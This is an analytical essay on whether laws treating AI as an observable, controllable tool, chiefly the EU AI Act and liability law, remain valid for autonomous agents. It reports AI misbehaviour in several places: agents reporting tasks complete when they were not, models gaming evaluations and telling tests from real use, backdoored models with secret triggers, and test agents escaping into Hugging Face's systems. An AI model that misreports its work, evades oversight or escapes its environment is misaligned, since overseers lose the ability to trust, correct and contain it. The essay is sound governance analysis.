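# Whether laws that treat AI systems as observable, controllable tools remain valid for advanced models

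## What it means to treat an AI system as an observable, controllable tool

A few of the laws that govern how firms build, sell and use artificial intelligence (AI) systems name AI expressly, as the European Union's AI Act does. Many more are older rules on products, negligence and professional duty, which courts and regulators apply to AI much as they would to other machines. Most of these laws rest on the tool assumption, which holds that people use an AI system as a thing they can observe and control, and are therefore responsible for its effects. There was little reason to doubt this assumption for a lathe or a spreadsheet. There is more reason to doubt it for language models that write and run code, operate other software and work for long stretches without supervision, and lawyers and engineers now disagree about whether laws built on it remain valid.

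Treating an AI system as an observable, controllable tool assumes three things. The first is that people can learn from tests, records or inspection what the system does, why it does it, and what it will do next. The second is that they can direct, correct, restrict or stop it in time to prevent harm. The third, which follows from the other two, is that the people who make or use the system are responsible for the damage it causes and cannot avoid that responsibility by blaming the machine. Observability and controllability are both matters of degree.

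### How product law relies on the three claims

Passenger lifts illustrate all three. The European Union's *Directive 2014/33/EU* (2014) sets their safety requirements. For observation, a fast lift must have a device that monitors and limits its speed. A manufacturer or installer that wants approval for a design gives an independent examiner its drawings, design calculations and test reports, and every lift comes with a logbook for repairs. For control, the car must have a device against free fall that works independently of the ropes and can stop it at full load and at the highest speed the installer anticipates. The lift must be impossible to start if that device is out of position. Lastly, a named person signs a declaration that the lift conforms, and installers keep the paperwork for ten years, according to the European Parliament's summary of the directive.

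The scheme works because engineers understand how lifts fall. A test at full load and top speed covers the worst case, and a real fall next year will resemble the test.

Rules for medical devices follow the same pattern. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2017/745* (2017), the maker of a radiotherapy machine must build it so that staff can reliably monitor and control the dose. Makers must also design the software in medical devices, and software that is itself a medical device, for repeatability and reliability. They must verify and validate this software too, which means it should behave in use as it did in testing.

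The third claim is clearest in liability law. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), which applies to products that reach the market after 8 December 2026, counts software as a product and makes manufacturers liable for damage that defects cause. To have "manufacturer's control" under the directive, a manufacturer need only authorise changes to the product or be able to supply updates. A developer can therefore meet the definition even if it cannot predict its model's next action.

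Observability also matters to the manufacturer's defences. A manufacturer escapes liability if it proves that the scientific and technical knowledge of the time did not allow anyone to discover the defect, which is a generous defence for opaque products. But if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, and the claimant shows that a defect or its causal role is likely, the court must presume it and the manufacturer has to rebut the presumption. The law can therefore still attribute a product's effects to its maker after some loss of observability, but it needs special rules on proof to do so.

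### How models and agents work

A language model is a neural network, a very long series of calculations whose result depends on millions or billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Developers start with arbitrary weights and have the network predict the next fragment of each passage in a huge body of text. After each batch of predictions, an automatic procedure adjusts the weights in the direction that would have slightly improved those predictions. Developers then train the model further, rewarding answers that people or automatic checks score highly, until it follows instructions and declines some requests. The model's behaviour results from the data, procedure and rewards that developers choose, whereas a conventional program follows rules that a programmer wrote and another programmer can find.

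On its own, a model turns text into more text. It becomes an AI agent when a developer connects it to other software and runs it in a loop. The model produces a command, the software executes it and returns the result, and the cycle repeats until the task ends. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) defines agents as systems designed to achieve goals with limited human supervision, and contrasts them with the earlier picture of generative AI as a tool whose harm depends on its user. Agents can also start other agents. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) warns that a single agent working at machine speed already exceeds a person's span of control, the number of subordinates one person can effectively supervise, and that the responsible person then has to reach every agent it has started.

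*Mind The Gap* (2026) criticises governments for defining AI agents in the language of human minds. For instance, a European Commission report credits agents with "reasoning", and guidance from New Zealand describes them as having an "agency" that lets them make decisions. The criticism seems fair, because the loop described above is computation, and a court that took "decides" literally might treat the machine as the decision-maker and overlook the firm that built the loop.

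### Why reading the code or the weights is not enough

An inspector who asks for a model's source code will learn little from it, because the code mostly specifies arithmetic that many models share. The behaviour lies in the weights, which cannot be read the way code can. *Can Open Be Too Open?* (2026) explains that a reader can look for faults in ordinary code by mapping it to what the software does, but no clear semantic link connects a language model's weights to its behaviour. The training data is too large for anyone to inspect in the necessary depth. Most outsiders never see the weights or the data. Developers of closed models give researchers only text to work with, as *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) explains, and even published weights leave open many questions about how training data shaped a model.

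Goworek, Hickey and colleagues (2026), in *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*, tested how much GPT-6 Astra, the language model that OpenAI released in September 2026, could learn from reading a network's weights. They first looked at a network that Astra had written, number by number, to play the computer game Breakout. Two language models translated it back into ordinary code, and the code chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 game states tested. The network was really a program written as weights, with only 815 of its 20,486 weights nonzero.

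The results were different for three networks that the researchers had trained on games of their own. Astra recovered where things sat on the board but mostly missed how the games worked, such as which action did what. The researchers then gave Astra pairs of small language models, each with 190 million weights, and asked it to pick the one they had poisoned so that a secret keyword made it produce gibberish. Astra succeeded in 10 of 10 runs when the poisoning lasted throughout training, and in 7 of 10, which is not clearly better than guessing, when it came at the end. It never found the keyword or described what the poisoned model would do.

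This three-day study had few runs per task and used networks far smaller than commercial ones. Its reader also had no tools for the poisoning test, so specialists with proper equipment might do better. Liu and Yang (2026) tested the effect of tools in *Computation, not weight access*. They trained small networks to predict deaths among simulated patients and planted a known relationship in most of them. Without tools, Astra recovered the relationship in all 12 runs on networks of 353 weights but became unreliable at 3,457 weights. With a calculator that could run the network, it succeeded in all 39 runs, on networks of up to 38,401 weights. It did just as well when the calculator hid the weights and returned only the network's predictions.

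For these networks, access to the weights added nothing measurable beyond what experiments revealed. This supports testing as a method, but the result carries over poorly to language models. The simulated networks took at most 20 inputs, which an auditor can vary one at a time. A language model accepts any text, so a test can cover only a small fraction of what users may type. *Weight Oracles* (2026) also notes that a hidden behaviour triggered by one particular input is hard to detect unless the inspector already knows that input.

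### Control and oversight

Writers on AI often use "control" and "oversight" interchangeably, but *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (Manheim and Homewood, 2025) distinguishes them by timing and purpose. Control operates before or during use to prevent failures, for example through built-in limits or a person who can halt the process. Oversight happens afterwards, or is carried out by management and regulators. It detects failures, remedies them, or gives firms a reason to avoid future ones, as liability and accident reporting do.

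A car has examples of both control and oversight. Engineers control fuel injection by setting its limits in advance, because it works too fast for a driver to supervise. The speedometer aids oversight by showing the driver a problem, but it prevents nothing until somebody brakes. Manheim and Homewood conclude that preventive oversight needs control, because an alarm is useful only if whoever hears it can intervene.

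Control and oversight also have different preconditions. Control needs a well-understood system, enough feedback, and either limits defined beforehand or a person able to judge on the spot. Oversight needs, above all, the ability to detect that something went wrong. It can repair the harm only if the harm is reversible, as a fraudulent bank transfer often is and a fatal dose of radiation is not.

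Legal texts tend to treat observing a system and controlling it as the same thing. "Human oversight" in Article 14 of the AI Act, for example, covers both watching a system and intervening in it. Manheim and Homewood worry that such wording lets a firm add a person who merely approves decisions the system has already made. They want developers to explain which risk the oversight addresses, why it is feasible, and how it could fail. Their paper is conceptual and contains no measurements, so it cannot show how often oversight fails in practice.

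### Degrees and levels of control

Supervision can be partly effective. Where nothing better exists, Manheim and Homewood suggest a rough measure:

coverage × detection × remediation

Suppose a firm monitors 90% of an agent's actions, detects 80% of the failures among them and corrects half of those it detects. It then corrects 36% of all failures (0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5), although each of the three rates might look respectable in a compliance report.

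*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. A controller must be able to set and change goals, and needs a working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening. The controller also needs enough capacity to cope with whatever gets in the way, which the literature calls requisite variety, and the parts of their system must work in compatible directions. Each of these conditions can be partly met. For example, a supervisor with an excellent dashboard and a single off switch can observe a great deal but intervene in only one way.

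Whether a system is controllable also depends on who is trying to control it. Suppose an office worker sets an agent to reorganise a firm's files and finds that she can neither follow what it is doing nor stop it. Her employer may still be able to cut off its access. If the model runs on the developer's servers, the developer can shut it down, and a state can order the developer to do so. The reverse also happens. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can run the model on their own hardware, and *Can Open Be Too Open?* stresses that the release cannot be undone. Each user may control their own copy, but the developer and the state can no longer withdraw the model.

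Chin and colleagues add that people can lose control of things they care about, such as a reliable food supply, through disruption alone. This can happen without any AI system gaining control, and with systems far less capable than superintelligence. The tool assumption is narrower and concerns control over the AI system itself.

### A description or a standard

The tool assumption can be read as descriptive, meaning that people can in fact observe and control AI systems, or as normative, meaning that a system must be observable and controllable before anyone may lawfully sell or run it. Much of the disagreement about AI law comes from confusing these two readings.

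A failure of control has different consequences for the description and the standard. Goworek and colleagues, explaining why inspectors want to audit models without running them, mention that language models have escaped from testing environments. Such an escape is a counterexample to the description but only a breach of the standard. Similarly, a lift that falls down its shaft does not invalidate the law on lifts. When a product is unsafe, the authorities keep it off the market, according to EU-OSHA, the European Union's agency for safety at work.

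Legal scholars easily slip between reading the tool assumption as a description of AI systems and reading it as a standard those systems must meet. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) observes that existing law developed to govern humans and human organisations. This is a point about description, since the law's assumptions about whom it addresses may no longer hold. *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems* (2026) holds that frontier systems are called agents precisely because people find their behaviour difficult, perhaps impossible, to detect at scale and steer. That claim contradicts the tool assumption as a description, but someone who treats the assumption as a standard could accept the claim in full and conclude that these systems are unlawful.

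The normative reading also has a weakness. If no system in a class can meet a standard, the standard either bans the whole class or goes unenforced, unless lawmakers soften it. For example, the lift directive's requirements are "imperatives", but where the state of the art puts an objective out of reach, the builder must come as close to it as possible. For lifts, the remaining gap is small. How large it would be for advanced AI models is a factual question, so even the normative reading needs evidence about what people can observe and control.

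Five main views compete on whether the tool assumption holds for advanced models, and they part on three points:

- View 1: existing law holds, because people answer for their machines.
- View 2: human oversight already fails with ordinary AI.
- View 3: autonomous agents need new legal duties and institutions.
- View 4: law can keep models observable and controllable.
- View 5: nobody should build systems beyond human control.
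- Disputed point 1: whether tests and records reveal how a model will behave.
- Disputed point 2: whether people can notice and stop it in time.
- Disputed point 3: whether control of a more capable system is possible in principle.

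## Where existing law depends on seeing and stopping AI systems

The European Union's AI Act sets out in unusual detail what people must be able to see in an AI system and how they must be able to stop it. Like the lift directive, it belongs to a family of more than 70 product-safety laws covering goods from toys to pressure vessels. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) traces basic concepts of the Act, such as "conformity assessment" and "substantial modification", to that family.

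Article 3(1) of the EU AI Act defines an AI system as a machine-based system that operates with some autonomy, may adapt after deployment, and infers from its input how to generate outputs, such as predictions or decisions, that can influence its surroundings. The lawmakers therefore expected autonomy and change, and they required firms to keep both within limits that people can supervise.

Most of the requirements apply only to high-risk systems. A system is high-risk if it is a regulated product that needs third-party assessment, such as a medical device, or a safety component of one. It is also high-risk if its provider intends it for one of the eight sensitive areas in the Act's Annex III, which include education, employment and law enforcement. Nannini and colleagues note that an agent that screens CVs must meet all the requirements, while one that summarises meeting notes must meet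 only transparency rules, even if both use the same technology.

### What each duty depends on

Article 9 requires the provider to run a risk management process throughout the system's life. The provider must also test the system before sale against predefined metrics and probabilistic thresholds, according to the text reprinted by the law firm activeMind.legal. This works if the provider can identify the risks beforehand and the system behaves in use much as it did in tests.

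A continuous process can also catch failures that appear only after sale. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) gives the example of adaptive pricing software at German petrol stations, which produced collusive prices. But Article 9 covers only risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through design, development or technical information, so it may not cover harm that arises when several firms' systems interact.

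Article 12, as Nannini and colleagues describe it, requires logs good enough for someone to trace what happened after a system went into use. An agent can meet this requirement well because the software around the model can record every command and result. The model's own account is less dependable. Nannini and colleagues cite tests by Shapira and colleagues in which agents reported tasks as complete when the state of the computer showed otherwise. Even an accurate list of commands does not show why the model produced them.

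Article 13 requires the system to be transparent enough for deployers to interpret its output and use it appropriately. A provider can pass on only what it knows, and most agents run on a model that another firm trained. The Act separately requires developers of general-purpose models to disclose information. Gardhouse and colleagues object that such a developer could report good performance across a broad range of tasks, add some general caveats, and leave the agent's provider with few ways to demand more.

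Article 15 requires a system to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to perform consistently throughout its life. The provider must declare the accuracy metrics in the instructions for use. The system must also be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, for instance through backups or fail-safe plans.

Accuracy can be judged only where there is a right answer, as there is for an image classifier. Gardhouse and colleagues contrast this with an agent that allocates scarce housing assistance, where efficiency, fairness and local priorities must be balanced and no single decision is plainly correct. Consistency is difficult for a different reason, which they illustrate with an experiment by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. In 2025 Anthropic had Claude run a small office shop. It found suppliers for the drinks employees wanted but lost money,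 partly by selling metal cubes below cost. A later version, with newer models and a second agent as "CEO", did much better in Anthropic's offices, but the same system lost more than $1,000 at the *Wall Street Journal* and gave away a games console. Models have improved a great deal since, so the losses are weak evidence about current agents, but the comparison still shows that a good result in one office was a poor guide to how the system would perform in the other.

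According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, deployers must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. They must monitor the system following the provider's instructions and keep any logs they control for at least six months. If they have reason to think the system may present a risk, they must inform the provider and the authorities and suspend its use. These duties all depend on the deployer noticing the problem and being able to suspend the system.

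### Human oversight under Article 14

Article 14 is the Act's clearest statement that people must be able to see and stop an AI system. Providers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The provider can build oversight measures into the system, specify measures for the deployer to implement, or do both, and the measures must match the system's risks, autonomy and context. Paragraph 4, as the European Commission's *Article 14* page reproduces it, lists what the overseer must be able to do, "as appropriate and proportionate":

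- **(a)** understand the system's relevant capacities and limitations, and monitor it well enough to detect and address anomalies, malfunctions and unexpected performance;
- **(b)** remain aware of the tendency to rely too heavily on a system's output, known as automation bias;
- **(c)** interpret the output correctly, with the help of whatever interpretation tools are available;
- **(d)** decide in any particular situation not to use the system, or to disregard, override or reverse its output;
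- **(e)** intervene in its operation, or interrupt it through a "stop" button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a "safe state".

Items (a) and (c) require observability, and items (d) and (e) require controllability. Item (b) is about the overseer's own habits.

Item (e) requires both that the system halt and that the halt leave it in a safe state, which Article 14 does not define. A lift car held motionless by its brake endangers nobody, but software can be harder to stop safely. If someone stops an agent after it has debited one account and before it has credited another, the halt itself causes a loss.

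The words "as appropriate and proportionate" soften the list. Nannini and colleagues read them to mean that a person need not approve every action in advance and that the provider's risk assessment determines when approval is needed. Article 14 sets a number of overseers only for remote biometric identification, where two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it, with exceptions for some police and border uses.

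### When the duties apply

None of these duties applies yet. The Act entered into force in August 2024, and its high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but lawmakers postponed them through a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus on AI. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now gives two dates:

| Type of high-risk system | Rules apply from |
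|---|---|
| Systems for the sensitive areas in Annex III | 2 December 2027 |
| Systems in regulated products under Annex I | 2 August 2028 |

The earlier date applies to employment systems, according to the law firm Cuatrecasas' summary, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. Deployers' duties start on the same two dates, as the annotated text in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 26* confirms. The Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) also lists later transitional deadlines of August 2030 for systems intended for public authorities and 31 December 2030 for components of certain large EU databases and other IT systems.

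Late technical standards were a main reason for the delay. The Act states its requirements in general terms, and the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are writing harmonised standards that turn those requirements into specifications. Once the EU cites such a standard in its Official Journal, the authorities presume that a provider who follows it complies with the corresponding requirement.

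Nannini and colleagues report that in early 2026 only the quality management standard had completed its public enquiry. The others were still working drafts, including the one on logging, transparency and human oversight. The risk management draft alone had attracted more than 400 requests for reconsideration. CEN and CENELEC were aiming for the fourth quarter of 2026, and in the middle of that year Gardhouse and colleagues still gave the same date.

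Finished standards may leave the hardest judgements to firms. Gardhouse and colleagues report that the accuracy standard offers metrics and methods but no threshold at which an agent is accurate enough to sell. Nannini and colleagues find a different weakness in ISO/IEC 42105, a draft international guide to human oversight. Its drafters had in mind a bounded system that presents separate outputs to a reviewer, which poorly describes several agents that pass work to one another.

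### A recruitment agent with one overseer

An example with invented figures shows what Article 14(4) would require in practice. An employer uses an agent to screen job applications. The agent is high-risk because Annex III lists recruitment. It reads and scores each CV, sends rejections and books interviews for the best candidates. It handles 400 applications an hour, so the one employee overseeing it has 9 seconds for each if she does nothing else.

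She can partly do what item (a) requires. Training can teach her what the agent does well and badly, and a dashboard can show her a sudden change, such as the share of applicants who pass falling from 20% to 5%. But the dashboard will not show her that the agent misread one nurse's foreign qualification, because that rejection looks like all the others.

Item (b) is the easiest to satisfy formally. An on-screen warning can remind her not to trust the scores too much, but it does not give her more time to question them.

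For item (c), the agent can attach two lines of reasons to each score. In 9 seconds, she can read those lines but cannot compare them with a three-page CV. The reasons may also be misleading. Gardhouse and colleagues cite research showing that a model's explanation does not necessarily reflect what shaped its behaviour.

Item (d) lets her override any of the 400 decisions, but she has to know which ones are wrong. If a proper check takes two minutes, she can check 30 applications an hour, or 7.5% of the total. Manheim and Homewood's measure of supervision multiplies coverage, detection and remediation. By that measure, if she picks applications at random, she will on average correct at most 7.5% of the errors, even if she catches and fixes every error in the applications she checks. She could do better by concentrating on borderline scores. To check every application, the employer would need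 14 overseers.

For item (e), the agent halts when she presses the stop button. But if she notices a fault after 45 minutes, the agent has already processed 300 applications. Stopping it then hardly leaves things in a safe state, because nobody can unsend the rejection emails and other candidates may have taken the interview slots.

It is unclear whether this arrangement would break the law. Article 14 sets no minimum time per decision. It requires the provider to make oversight possible, but the employer decides how many people to assign. Article 26 requires "necessary support" for overseers but also lets employers organise their own resources. A court would have to decide whether 9 seconds can ever be enough for effective oversight.

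Better design would solve part of the problem. If the agent held all rejections and bookings for 24 hours, the overseer could halt it during the first day before any decision became irreversible. The provider could also limit how fast the agent makes decisions and send unusual CVs to the overseer first. These changes would give her time to reverse the errors she notices. She would still miss most of the errors that resemble correct decisions, although rejected applicants might report some of them. Article 26 helps a little by requiring deployers to tell people when a high-risk system helps to make decisions about them.

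### Stop buttons and rollback for agents with open-ended tasks

Recruitment is a narrow task, but Gardhouse and colleagues argue that stopping an agent and reversing its actions become much harder when it pursues broad goals in unfamiliar settings. A kill switch shuts a system down when a particular event occurs, so somebody has to specify that event in advance. An agent in a new situation may cause harm in a way that nobody specified, without triggering the shutdown.

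This argument is strongest against automatic shutdown. The button in Article 14(4)(e) can also be manual, and a person can press it on a general suspicion, without a predefined trigger. But this only helps if the person becomes suspicious in time. Gardhouse and colleagues doubt that this will happen, because agents can work faster than people and start or interact with other agents, and because people understand little of how a model arrives at its actions.

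Rollback returns a system to an earlier condition, so it works only when there is a safe state to return to. A programmer can restore a deleted file from a backup, but if an agent has published a customer's medical history, restoring the database does not make the information private again. Some consequential actions leave no safe state to return to, and the only protection is to stop the agent before it acts. Gardhouse and colleagues add that close supervision is expensive and defeats much of the purpose of using an agent, which is that it works by itself.

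They also find a gap between the duties of providers and deployers. The provider must build in or specify the oversight measures, while the deployer must follow the instructions for use and monitor the system. In their view, this does not clearly oblige the deployer to set up complex oversight, and they conclude that deployers are not required to implement the measures that providers specify. The text does not support that conclusion, because Article 26 refers to the deployer's freedom to organise its resources "for the purpose of implementing the human oversight measures indicated by the provider", which makes little sense if the deployer may ignore them. Still, the text is vague about how much the deployer must do, which matters because the deployer decides which tools and permissions the agent gets.

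Gardhouse and colleagues draw three general lessons for lawmakers. One is that rules centred on a particular model or system will miss risks that depend on its surroundings. For example, an agent that drafts letters becomes more dangerous when an employer connects it to the payroll system, even if its stated purpose stays the same. Classifying systems by purpose is difficult even without agents. Gardhouse and colleagues cite an expert study that could not conclusively classify nearly 40% of the 106 uses of AI it examined. In May 2026 the European Commission tried to close one loophole with draft guidelines. Under these, a disclaimer alone does not take a general-purpose system out of the high-risk category if high-risk uses remain feasible and foreseeable.

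Gardhouse and colleagues also describe a many-hands problem, in which one firm trains the model, a second builds the agent and a third uses it, so none of them has a complete view of the risks. The firms that make the tools an agent uses often fall outside the EU AI Act's categories, and only contracts oblige them to share information. Gardhouse and colleagues suggest that the EU's AI Office or another central body pool the information that firms already report.

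The Act relies largely on reports that firms file before sale or at intervals, and a report that was accurate when filed may be out of date once an agent has new tools. Gardhouse and colleagues want regulators to have continuing access to information about how agents behave, which takes staff. The AI Office had 125 employees for all of its tasks in late 2025. METR, a private organisation, employed about 30 people to test advanced models almost exclusively for risks from agents.

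### Whether the Act already covers agents

Nannini and colleagues start from the same difficulties but find less wrong with the law. The Act never uses "agent" as a legal category, and they think this is deliberate, because a definition based on function does not need updating whenever the technology changes. An agent meets every element of the definition in Article 3(1). For them, the open question is how a provider can build an agent that satisfies the requirements.

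Their answer relies on limits outside the model. An instruction such as "do not delete files" is not a security control, because the model may not follow it. If an agent only has to summarise emails, the provider should give it software access to read the inbox but not to send or delete anything. They want a person to confirm each irreversible action that carries an unacceptable risk before the agent takes it. Meanwhile, the agent could continue with any work that does not depend on that action. This partly answers the worry about cost, because one pending decision would no longer hold up the whole task.

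They are stricter about agents whose behaviour changes over time. Article 3(23) of the Act defines a substantial modification as a change after sale that the provider did not foresee or plan in its initial assessment, and that affects compliance or alters the intended purpose. Nannini and colleagues apply this definition to several kinds of change:

- An agent that chooses among documented tools, or looks up documents, has not changed substantially if the provider foresaw and tested this behaviour.
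- An agent whose weights change as it learns from its users may well have changed substantially, unless the provider assessed that learning beforehand.
- The most difficult case is an agent whose behaviour drifts in unforeseen ways, for example because it accumulates memories across sessions or combines its tools in new ways.

A model's outputs vary from run to run even without drift. Without good records, a provider cannot tell drift from this ordinary variation, so it does not know whether the agent is still within the limits the provider assessed. Nannini and colleagues infer that such a provider cannot show compliance with the rules on logging, oversight, accuracy and robustness. They conclude that high-risk agents with untraceable drift cannot currently be placed on the EU market.

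The recruitment agent shows what tracing drift might involve. Suppose it keeps notes on which candidates the managers liked, and after three months it favours graduates of a few universities, although its weights haven't changed. The provider could save dated copies of the agent's notes, tools and settings, and have each version score the same 500 test applications. It would then have a good chance of detecting the shift and finding its source, whereas a provider that saves nothing has to rely on complaints.

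Nannini and colleagues wrote in April 2026 that the requirements were already binding, but the high-risk rules did not apply then and will not until December 2027 at the earliest, so their conclusion is better read as a forecast of what will be unlawful. Its reach also depends on how many agents change in "untraceable" ways, which is disputed. Few lawyers would defend selling a high-risk system whose changes its maker cannot follow. Nannini and colleagues analysed legal texts and draft standards and did not measure drift in commercial agents. They do argue that no validated methods for measuring it in groups of agents have been published yet, which suggests that the problem is common.

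They also concede that one part of the legal framework fits badly. Under the European Commission's general guide to product law, whether a software change creates a new product depends partly on whether the change introduced a new hazard and whether someone then made the modified product available. That test suits a firmware update, which happens on a particular day, but an agent that changes a little with each task has no such day for the authorities to examine.

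Both papers therefore find that many current agents would struggle to meet Article 14, but they disagree on who should respond. Gardhouse and colleagues think the article's assumptions about agents are wrong and want lawmakers to change course. Nannini and colleagues treat those assumptions as a standard and expect providers to redesign their agents or keep them out of high-risk uses. Article 14 supports this stricter reading because it sets design requirements for providers without claiming that existing systems already meet them.

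### The same premise outside Europe

The United States has no general statute like the AI Act, but its best-known guidance on AI risk rests on similar premises. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, published its voluntary *AI Risk Management Framework* in January 2023. As *Mind The Gap* quotes it, the framework defines an AI system as one that generates outputs "for a given set of objectives", and it allows for arrangements from fully manual to fully autonomous. The framework depends heavily on observability because it says firms should manage risks by testing, evaluating, verifying and validating a system throughout its life.

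*Mind The Gap* objects that such testing compares a fixed output with a known baseline, whereas an agent may take different steps each time it performs a task. This objection is only partly right. A tester can give an agent the same task a hundred times and count how often it causes damage, without predicting the steps it will take. But the tester learns little from this about tasks they did not think of.

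*Mind The Gap* surveys eleven texts: the AI Act; the NIST framework; guidance from the OECD, the G7, European and British data protection authorities, Singapore, New Zealand and New South Wales; a European Commission report; and an academic proposal. Most of these texts are not legally binding, so the survey is better evidence of how officials think about agents than of what the law requires.

According to *Mind The Gap*, the texts repeatedly focus on the wrong features of AI systems. The G7 singles out "the most advanced foundation models", although an older model with permission to change a database can do more damage than a newer one that only writes text. The European Data Protection Supervisor reserves the term "agentic AI" for systems that coordinate several agents, which leaves out a single agent with powerful tools. These features matter less in practice than which software an agent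 can use, what permissions it has, and how well its operator isolates it from other systems.

*Mind The Gap* is inconsistent about how far developers can control agents. It criticises the AI Act by arguing that an agent's intermediate steps are inherently unforeseeable. But in response to the British data protection regulator's warning that an agent's purposes may be too wide, it argues that instructions and tool access strictly bind the agent, and it blames developers for poor access controls. The two claims are compatible if a developer can limit what an agent can do without foreseeing how it will act within those limits. Technical permissions can set such limits, but written instructions are much weaker, for the reason Nannini and colleagues give.

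The survey also rejects the common idea that autonomy comes in levels, and argues that the decisive change occurs when a developer places a model in a loop with tools. This distinction helps to recognise an agent, but degrees of autonomy still matter for oversight. An overseer has much more control over a system that asks for approval before every payment than over one that makes a thousand payments before anyone reviews them.

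The laws' approach to testing dates from a time when most regulated AI systems did one job. *Distinguishing Predictive and Generative AI in Regulation* (Wang, Selbst and colleagues, 2025) argues that policymakers developed many of their regulatory tools for predictive AI, which estimates a particular outcome, such as whether a borrower will repay a loan. A developer trains such a system on past cases and tests it on other past cases with known outcomes. This gives the evaluator a clear target, a limited range of uses to cover, and results that others can reproduce.

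People use generative models for many tasks, from writing children's stories to drafting legal documents, so evaluators test general abilities, often with multiple-choice questions. Wang and colleagues consider scores on these tests only tenuously linked to performance on a real task. Small changes in instructions or further training can also alter the results. Wang and colleagues recommend that lawmakers regulate particular uses and their effects, and rely less on technical features of the model.

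The AI Act's high-risk category already follows that advice to some extent, since it depends on what a system is for. But the Act's tests still suit predictive systems best. An evaluator can compare the recruitment agent's scores with experienced recruiters' judgements of the same applications, as with an older scoring program. The evaluator has no comparable reference for judging the emails the agent writes, the questions it asks candidates, or what it does when a calendar system returns an error.

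## The view that existing law holds because people answer for their machines

People have long had to pay for harm done by things they could not fully predict or control. Under the common law, the judge-made law of England and the United States, someone who keeps a tiger is liable if it mauls a neighbour, however strong the cage was. A firm that blasts rock usually pays for the damage even if it took every precaution. Employers pay for wrongs that employees commit in the course of their work, including many that the employer forbade.

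The closest precedent for an escaped AI agent may be *Rylands v Fletcher*, which the House of Lords decided in 1868. A mill owner had hired contractors to build a reservoir, and the water burst through disused shafts underneath it and flooded a neighbour's coal mine. The mill owner had not known about the shafts, but he still had to pay, because anyone who keeps something on their land that is likely to do harm if it escapes does so at their own risk.

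Lawyers who hold this view conclude that an agent's autonomy leaves no gap in the law, because the firm that chose to build the agent, connect it to tools and run it is responsible for the consequences. This argument defends the part of the tool assumption that concerns responsibility. It depends little on whether the firm can observe or control the agent, just as a tiger's keeper is liable even if he doesn't understand the animal and can't control it.

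The comparison with employees is the weakest of these. An employer is liable because the employee committed a wrong, and software cannot commit one unless lawmakers make it a legal person. The owner of the tiger or the reservoir is liable merely for keeping something dangerous that escaped.

### Control as a matter of institutions

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, made the best-known technical case for this view in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They use "normal" to mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which transformed societies without becoming a separate species. They offer the phrase as a description of current AI, a forecast and a recommendation. They regard AI as a tool that people can and should control, so they accept the tool assumption as both a description and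 a standard.

*AI as Normal Technology* argues that control depends mostly on institutions and on choices about deployment. For example, a bank that has an agent prepare payments can withhold permission to send them, monitor what the agent does, and give it more responsibility only after it has done well at less important work. The bank can do all this without understanding the model's weights. In the future the paper describes, people and organisations remain mainly in control, and controlling AI makes up a growing share of people's jobs.

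In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing left their test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. An argument about deployment is harder to apply here because OpenAI had not yet deployed the main model involved, but a developer's choice of test environment is also an institutional choice. A commentary on the legal news site Mondaq describes the escape as people setting up an experiment without understanding that their safeguards were flawed.

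In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor write that institutions will have to react to unforeseeable impacts. They recommend resilience, the capacity to withstand harm and recover from it, over trying to prevent every harm. They are writing about effects on society more than a single agent's next action. Still, their expectation of unforeseeable impacts is uncomfortable for lawyers who rely on negligence, because negligence makes people pay only for harm they should have foreseen.

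### Negligence

Suppose an agent under test enters someone else's computer system and takes data, much as happened to Hugging Face. To win a negligence claim, the system's owner must prove that the developer owed it a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and thereby caused foreseeable damage. The California Senate Judiciary Committee summarises the state's general rule as making people responsible for injuries caused by their lack of ordinary care. The rule does not depend on the kind of machine involved.

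Whether a developer is liable depends largely on how precisely it had to foresee the harm. Courts usually ask whether it could have foreseen that kind of harm, and the exact sequence of events matters less. In *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), a boy knocked a paraffin lamp into an open manhole and was burned in an explosion that nobody could have expected. He won because burns were a foreseeable result of leaving a lit lamp near a hole where children played. By the same reasoning, a developer need not have foreseen which company's systems its agent would enter, or how, to be liable.

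Researchers had publicly warned of this kind of harm before July 2026. In February, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) wrote in the *International AI Safety Report* that it had become more common for models to exploit loopholes in evaluations and to distinguish tests from real use. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack on Hugging Face "entirely foreseeable". It alleges that in the weeks before the attack, OpenAI ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped and were misusing other firms' resources. If the state proves this, foreseeability will be easy to establish against OpenAI, but it would be harder to establish against a careful developer whose agent failed in a way that nobody had seen before.

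Such first-time failures may become a smaller problem as incidents accumulate. OpenAI called the July incident unprecedented but expected similar ones to become more common. The Mondaq commentary raises the question of whether that expectation makes the next escape foreseeable even if the first was not, and it probably does.

The claimant must also show what a reasonable developer would have done differently. TechRadar's *When AI agents go rogue, the law doesn’t disappear*, a column by an adviser at a security company, points out that firms often blame a "misconfiguration" as if it were bad luck. Admitting a misconfiguration may help the claimant in court, because investigators will ask why the agent had more access than its task required and why nobody was monitoring it.

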